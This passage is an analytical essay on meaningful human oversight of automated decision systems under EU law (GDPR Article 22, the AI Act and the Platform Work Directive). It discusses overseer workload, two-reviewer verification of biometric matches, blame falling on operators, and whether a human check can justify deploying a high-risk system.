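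Organisations would rather avoid these restrictions, and the easiest way is to put an employee between the software and the decision. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes guidelines from the European data protection authorities, under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The guidelines also call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If a housing office's only reviewer approves every refusal without reading it, the office's decisions are probably still solely automated in law.

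According to the consultation paper, nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful. Levitina (2024) similarly argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. A rule against token gestures is easy to apply to someone who clicks 300 times an hour, but much harder to apply to a Polish counsellor who talks to each person for five minutes and then nearly always accepts the profile.

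In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. Had the Court accepted this argument, neither organisation might have had to answer for the score, because the bank would not know how it was calculated and SCHUFA would not count as having decided anything.

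Under the judgment, the loan officer's actual behaviour matters more than her formal right to ignore the score. If a low score leads to a refusal in almost every case, Article 22 still applies to the score despite her involvement. But the Court set no percentage, and she may often agree with the score only because it is good. Someone applying the test would also want to know how long she spent on each application, what else she looked at, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the score.

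The EDPS suggests a practical rule along the same lines, though it says its guidance is not a legal interpretation. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system decides by itself and organise oversight accordingly. In Durham, England, a tool called HART rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about each suspect but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the rating. Under the suggested rule, the police would have presumed that HART decided by itself, and then asked what safeguards it needed.

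### Protection for overseers on work platforms

The AI Act requires that overseers have the necessary authority, but it does not cover what happens to them when they use it. The EU's Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers this for companies that organise work through an app, such as delivery and ride-hailing services. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

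Article 10 requires a platform to provide enough staff to oversee the effects of its automated decisions. These staff must have the competence, training and authority for the work, including the authority to override such decisions. The law must protect them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing it. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Under Article 11, a worker can ask for a review of such a decision and must get a reasoned reply within two weeks.

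Suppose a delivery company's software proposes closing the accounts of 40 couriers for suspected fraud, and the overseer rejects 25 of the proposals. If the company dismisses her for rejecting so many, it breaks the national law that implements the directive. On paper, this deals with P in the earlier formula. In practice, the company might not renew her contract, or might set a target of 60 cases an hour that leaves no time to reject anything. She could argue that the non-renewal was adverse treatment, but she would have to link it to her overrides. The target might be harder to challenge because it would apply to everyone, although she could cite the requirement for enough staff.

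The directive protects only people who oversee platform work, and the AI Act gives the nurse in the emergency department no equivalent protection. She could argue that a hospital which punishes overrides has not given her the "necessary authority" that Article 26(2) requires. This seems the better reading, because she cannot reduce any risk with a power she is afraid to use. But the hospital owes this duty to the authorities, and the article does not protect her job, so she would have to rely on national employment law.

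### Time, workload and support

The EDPS advises organisations to give overseers stable contracts, fair pay, healthy working hours and enough time, and to ensure that they can override the system without fear of open or hidden consequences. But organisations often buy software to make decisions faster, and careful review uses up some of the time they hoped to save.

The time an overseer needs depends on the judgement. In the EDPS's example, it takes a moment to confirm that a picture shows a person driving, and longer to decide whether the driver is committing an offence. A deployer can use the review time to calculate how many overseers it needs. If a benefits office makes 1,200 decisions a week and a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes 200 hours. The office needs seven overseers if each can review files for 30 hours a week. A single overseer would have only a minute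 and a half for each file.

An office that cannot afford seven overseers has to choose what to give up. Experience suggests that having its one overseer skim all 1,200 files achieves little. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every mark and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases, though the workshops did not measure whether this caught more errors.

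The overseer could instead review a sample properly. At ten minutes each, she can manage 180 files a week, or 15%. The EDPS accepts sampling where the volume is high, but warns that it usually happens after the decision has taken effect and does not protect people outside the sample. The EDPS recommends samples that cover different groups and more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Sampling is a good way to find out that the software treats single parents badly, but it does little for a single parent who has already been refused unless the office then reopens similar cases.

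Performance targets can undermine any of these arrangements. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff formally responsible for checking the notices often processed them without proper review, because management rewarded volume over accuracy. The scheme calculated many debts by an unlawful method of averaging income. More careful checking could not have fixed that, but staff might have exposed the problem earlier if management had rewarded them for stopping notices.

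Overseers may also follow their employer's interests even when no one sets them a target or threatens them. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, participants tended to put the company's interests above fairness, even when those interests were only implied. An employer that wants its recruiters to stop discriminatory rejections therefore has to say so, and probably has to support them when doing so delays a profitable hire. The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how far staff depend on the system and whether the workplace culture encourages them to challenge it. Internal auditors might be reluctant to report that managers are at fault.

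### Two people for one match

The AI Act requires more than one overseer for remote biometric identification, a kind of high-risk AI system that identifies people by comparing, for example, faces on a camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independently the two reviewers judge. If each accepts 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both accept 9% of false matches (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer always copies the first, the figure stays at 30%.

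| How the second reviewer decides | False matches that both accept |
|---|---|
| Independently of the first | 9% |
| Without seeing the first answer, but half the false matches are lookalikes | 13% |
| Copies the first half of the time | 19.5% |
| Always copies the first | 30% |

In the second row, each reviewer accepts 10% of the easy false matches and 50% of the lookalikes, still 30% on average. Both accept 1% of the easy ones and 25% of the lookalikes, or 13% overall. Two honest reviewers who never confer can make the same mistake because they are looking at the same misleading photograph. The rule will therefore usually prevent fewer false matches than the 9% suggests, and it will help least with people who look alike.

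A second reviewer also stops some correct matches. If two independent reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of correct matches, only 81% get through. This loss seems acceptable when a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person, but less so when the police are searching for a missing child.

The EDPS describes a sequential check, in which one person reviews another's decision, and a parallel check, in which both decide without knowing the other's answer, so that one judgement doesn't influence the other. The Act's word "separately" fits the parallel check better, but it does not clearly forbid showing the second reviewer the first one's decision. Recital 73 allows one reviewer to be the system's operator, who may already be convinced that she has found her suspect. If she also manages the other reviewer, his confirmation may be worth very little. In Skitka's flight simulator study,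 working in pairs did not change how often people followed wrong instructions.

A police force could make the two-reviewer rule work better by having each reviewer record an answer before seeing the other's, and by choosing a second reviewer who does not report to the first. It could then add known false matches and measure how often both reviewers accept the same one. If each accepts 30% and both accept 28%, the second reviewer adds little, even though the log records two reviews.

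The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the areas where a false match can do the most harm and where authorities are most likely to use remote identification. How many false matches are checked a second time will therefore depend largely on national legislators.

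## Whether human oversight can justify using a high-risk system

Rules such as the one on two reviewers are based on the assumption that a human check can make a risky use of AI acceptable. Suppose a city wants software to decide applications for housing benefit, but in tests the software gets 50 of every 1,000 wrong, and the city's lawyers think this is too many. The city then assigns an official to check the decisions and uses this check to justify going ahead.

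Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that she is usually a bad reason. He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others allow officials to use an algorithm's advice as long as they remain free to depart from it. The third approach requires human involvement to be "meaningful", for example through training or explanations. His argument against all three has two premises and a conclusion:

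1. People cannot perform the oversight functions that these policies assign to them.
2. The policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable, and they help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.
3. So an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then review this justification, and the agency should adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

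### Can people do what the policies ask?

Taken literally, the first premise is too strong. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and one in ten bail judges in the American study improved on the algorithm. For other tasks, the premise holds for everyone. No driver can prevent a crash with only one second to react, and no recruiter can tell from a single application that software scores women slightly too low.

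A weaker premise would be that overseers often fail and that nobody can tell from the text of a policy whether they will. This is much easier to defend and still supports most of Green's conclusion. If oversight works in some offices and not in others, the city has to find out whether it works in its own. The exceptions are a reason not to give up on human oversight altogether, but they don't entitle the city to assume that its own official will be one of them.

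### Does oversight make bad systems look acceptable?

The second premise depends on what else the law demands. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only solely automated decisions, so the city benefits directly, in legal terms, from adding an official who is genuinely involved. Similarly, in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. It reasoned partly that judges could disagree with a score.

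Under the AI Act, providing for human oversight does not excuse the provider of a high-risk system from the Act's other requirements or from a conformity assessment before sale. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe oversight as one layer in a larger risk management system, because it cannot address every risk. If the other layers work, the software's acceptability does not depend on the official who oversees it.

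But Green's worry still applies to the residual risks. Article 9 allows a provider to sell a system if it judges the remaining risks acceptable, and oversight counts among the measures that reduce them. Say the provider considers 10 wrong decisions per 1,000 acceptable, and its software makes 50. If it assumes that overseers correct 80% of them, 10 remain and the software passes. If they correct only 40%, 30 remain, plus any right decisions they wrongly change. Whether the software goes on sale can therefore depend on the provider's assumption about overseers. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to check that assumption before the sale.

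Article 27 comes closest to Green's first stage. It requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems, and to describe how they will implement human oversight. Green asks for more than a description. The city could describe a review by a trained official without showing that she catches any errors.

Human oversight can also affect what applicants believe about a system. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, criticise the EU for equating trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable, and warn that people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are. An ineffective overseer could widen that gap, because an applicant who reads "an official has reviewed your case" will probably assume that the official read it.

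### The overseer who takes the blame

Part of the second premise is that oversight moves blame away from institutions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the best-known account of how this happens. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the technology.

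One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the pumps that would have helped. In a headline less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error.

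Elish objects that the story left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, though she does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. Even the presidential commission, which described systemic problems, wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

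Certification can have the same effect even without press coverage. In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover itself goes wrong, as it did on Air France 447, only the pilot can be counted as having failed under these rules.

Blame for the Therac-25 overdoses fell on the manufacturer rather than the operators. Elish points out that the operators could not see the malfunction, that the machine had not done what its designers intended, and that investigators had already found the fault when the accidents became widely known. By that reasoning, overseers under the AI Act are quite exposed to blame. Software with a declared error rate of 5% is working as specified when it ranks a man with chest pain ninth, and the nurse has both the list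 and an override button in front of her.

Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but the Tempe crash led to both. Arizona prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, so the blame was not entirely misplaced, but Uber's design and staffing choices had left her little help.

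The AI Act's split of duties between provider and deployer only partly prevents this. Articles 14 and 26 place no duties on the nurse, so an authority that finds the oversight ineffective has to pursue the provider or the hospital. However, the articles do not stop the hospital from disciplining her or a prosecutor from charging her under national law, and they contain no defence for an overseer who lacked the time or information to do better.

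The split may even make the nurse's position worse. The provider can show that it warned about automation bias, and the hospital can show that it trained her. If both appear to have done their part, the simplest remaining explanation for a wrong ranking is that the nurse made a mistake. According to Gaube and colleagues, the most critical danger of badly designed oversight is that it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so, which creates an illusion of control. Logs could also make the overseer look at fault. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified a match, but not to show how many other matches they had to verify that hour.

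Civil liability law will give injured people a better alternative to suing the overseer. Bauer (2026) recounts in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive from its work programme in February 2025, but that member states must put a new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new directive makes defects easier to prove when a product is technically complex, so a patient injured by faulty software could claim against the manufacturer. But it covers harm such as injury and damaged property, so it will not help someone who has unjustly lost a job or a benefit.

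### What an institution should have to prove

One objection to Green's conclusion is that it holds software to a higher standard than the people it replaces. The city's officials did not have to prove their accuracy before they started deciding applications by hand. Suppose they get 80 of every 1,000 wrong, while the software gets 50 wrong even with an overseer who does nothing. If the city handles 20,000 applications a year, delaying the software for a year to gather evidence would lead to 600 more wrong decisions. Those decisions would harm applicants, but that harm never appears in reports on algorithmic harm.

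This is a serious objection to demanding perfect or lengthy proof, but a less serious one to demanding a comparison. The city could satisfy Green's first stage by showing that the software and its overseer together do better than the present officials. The Swedish mammography trial provided this kind of evidence by testing radiologists and software together, without requiring either to be good enough alone. There is also some reason to demand more of software than of a new official. An official who misunderstands the rule on single parents gets her own files wrong until a colleague notices, while software with the same fault gets all single parents' files wrong on the same day.

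The city can also reduce the downsides of delay by running the software alongside its officials for a few months without letting the outputs take effect. During that time, the future overseers can judge the outputs, including some deliberately planted errors. The amount of evidence needed should depend on the harm at stake and how easily the city can undo a mistake, so a tool that sorts post does not need a trial.

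Democratic approval is harder to generalise. Green writes about government, but the AI Act also covers private employers and lenders, which have no electorate. Even in a city, a majority may approve a system whose mistakes harm a minority. Public review at least forces the city to publish its evidence, which may matter more than the vote.

### Oversight designed for bad overseers

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, has much the same doubts as Green. Overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and the AI Act gives little guidance on making them effective. Green asks institutions to prove that oversight works before they use a system, whereas Laux asks them to design oversight on the assumption that any overseer may be incompetent or biased.

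He takes the idea from democratic theory. A constitution limits rulers' terms, divides their powers, makes them give reasons and lets courts overrule them, so it does not rely on finding good rulers. Democratic theory does not treat distrust as a failure of the system. According to *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, distrust can prevent misbehaviour and keep institutions in check if proper oversight channels it.

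In the city's benefits office, the same devices might look like this:

- The overseer gives a short reason for accepting a doubtful refusal as well as for overriding one.
- Her assignment ends after a year, and the office renews it only if she has done well on seeded errors.
- Two or three people decide the cases that are hardest to undo.
- The manager who bought the software does not choose the overseers or assess them.
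- A second team outside the department re-examines a random sample, and applicants can appeal to someone who had no part in the decision.
- The office publishes how often the second team disagreed with the first.

Rechecking a small sample of files can expose a bad overseer. Suppose she lets 200 wrong refusals through in a year, and the second team rechecks 5% of her files and catches half of the errors in them. The team should find about five, and the chance that it finds none is below 1%. But about 195 applicants will still have a wrong refusal unless the office reopens the other files. Sampling is better for finding bad overseers than for correcting bad decisions, so the office has to act on what the sample reveals.

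Having a second team check the overseers also costs money and reduces goodwill. The second team may share the first team's prejudices, and adding a third team to check the second would raise the same problem. An overseer who feels under suspicion may start to write reasons that protect her instead of looking for errors. The office can reduce that risk by using the results mainly for feedback and applying the same checks to managers.

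The AI Act contains little of this. The clearest instance is the requirement for two reviewers of a biometric match. Otherwise, Article 26(2) leaves it to the deployer to pick competent people. Laux's approach would strengthen that safeguard considerably, but it doesn't establish when the city should give up on the software. If no arrangement of overseers can catch the software's errors in time, distrusting the overseers more won't help, and Green's question about whether to use the software comes first.

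### Contractual penalties for failed oversight

Oversight that passes a test on the first day can get worse, because people lose skills they seldom use. Customers can't see the decline in the system's outputs. Bauer models one possible remedy, a contract in which the provider promises to pay if the human fallback fails.

Suppose an employer hires a firm that screens job applicants with software and human experts. A failure would cost the employer €100,000, but it can prove only half of the failures. The firm has to promise at least €200,000 per proven failure for the employer to recover its losses on average. If the experts check the software with a tool built on the same underlying model, they may share its blind spots. Should this lower the chance of proof from 50% to 40%, the promise has to rise to €250,000. In general, the payment must be at least

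v / (θ₀ · (1 − ξκ)),

where v is the loss, θ₀ the basic chance of proving a failure, ξ the degree to which the system and its checkers rely on the same model, and κ the share of AI errors that they have in common. A firm with neglected experts cannot afford such a promise for long, so the promise tells the employer something about the oversight that the outputs don't.

However, courts may refuse to enforce the promised payment. If they cut it to the actual loss of €100,000, it is too small to compensate the employer whenever some failures go unproven. Since 2015, English courts have been more flexible, enforcing a penalty above the loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer asks what would happen if they treated maintaining human oversight as such an interest.

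In the model, courts recognise the interest only where customers can tell real oversight from neglected oversight and pay for it. Customers can do this only if they expect courts to enforce large penalties. Because each condition depends on the other, there can be two stable outcomes, one with large penalties and one with compensation only. With Bauer's figures for England, the expected penalty falls towards plain compensation if it starts below 1.77 times the loss and rises if it starts above. If insurers stop covering AI failures for long enough, firms can no longer afford to promise large penalties, and the expected penalty may drop below that threshold. It would then stay there even after the insurers returned.

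These results depend on strong assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised such an interest, and chose the model's figures from legal sources and an earlier model rather than estimating them from market data. A computer has checked the logic of part of the proof, but not its premises. The model covers penalties in contracts, not fines under the AI Act. It protects the paying customer but not the rejected applicant, who has no contract to enforce. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm and discloses this, also notes that the parties could avoid the trap by drafting a different kind of clause. The most useful point does not depend on the figures. If most failures of oversight stay hidden, a penalty equal to the loss is too small to show that the oversight is real.

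### A human decision for its own sake

So far we have judged overseers by the harm they prevent. Some people believe that a human should make certain decisions even if the decisions are no more accurate as a result. To consider this claim separately from accuracy, suppose that the city's software and its officials make mistakes equally often, and that the software has just refused a woman housing benefit.

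The best defence begins with the woman's chance to be heard. She may have a reason that the form has no field for, such as a brother who is on the lease but left a year ago. An official can ask her a question, reconsider which facts matter, and answer her argument. This defence appeals to dignity, because even if the refusal stands, someone has treated her as a person with something to say. It also appeals to legitimacy, because a public decision needs someone who holds public authority and answers for its use.

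Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, whom Green cites on this question, add that whoever judges should also be someone who could be judged. Software that decides housing benefit claims doesn't meet this condition, because it will never need the benefit itself, as an official might.

Laux and Ruschemeier make two further points in its favour. They suggest that the AI Act's one-sided concern with over-reliance could reflect a choice to put human autonomy first, even if people sometimes make mistakes as a result. They also note that in legal proceedings no outside standard can establish that a judgment was correct, and only another legal procedure can assess it. If so, accuracy alone cannot make a court's decision acceptable, because nobody can measure it independently of the procedure.

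But a powerless human provides none of these things. If the official cannot change the refusal, the woman's story about her brother makes no difference. The conversation may even be an insult, because it invites her to plead with someone who has no say. An official who signs 300 refusals an hour does not know who she is refusing and cannot answer for decisions she neither made nor understood. The value of a human decision therefore depends on much the same conditions as effective oversight: power, time and access to the facts.

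A human with real power to decide can still be the wrong choice if she makes more mistakes than the software. If officials wrongly refuse benefits to 70 people in every 1,000 and the software wrongly refuses 50, giving everyone a human decision leaves 20 more people without money for rent. Those people could reasonably say that the city would show more respect for their dignity by getting the answer right. Aziz Huq has argued that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better than a right to a human one. That seems persuasive for benefits with clear rules, but less so for custody disputes or criminal sentences, where people disagree about what a right answer would be.

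The city might not have to choose. If it has 30 hours of an official's time for every 1,000 decisions, it can spend 1.8 minutes on each file, or it can let the software decide and give half an hour to each of 60 people who ask for a hearing. The hearings serve dignity far better, provided that the official can reverse the decision and the applicant keeps her home while she waits. The GDPR's right to human intervention already supports this approach, but Article 14 of the AI Act does not, since the overseer it requires need never meet the person concerned.

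Hearings on request favour people who know how to ask. A woman who cannot read the refusal letter, or who has learned to expect little from officials, will probably not be among the 60. The city would have to look for people like her, for instance by telephoning a sample of those it has refused.
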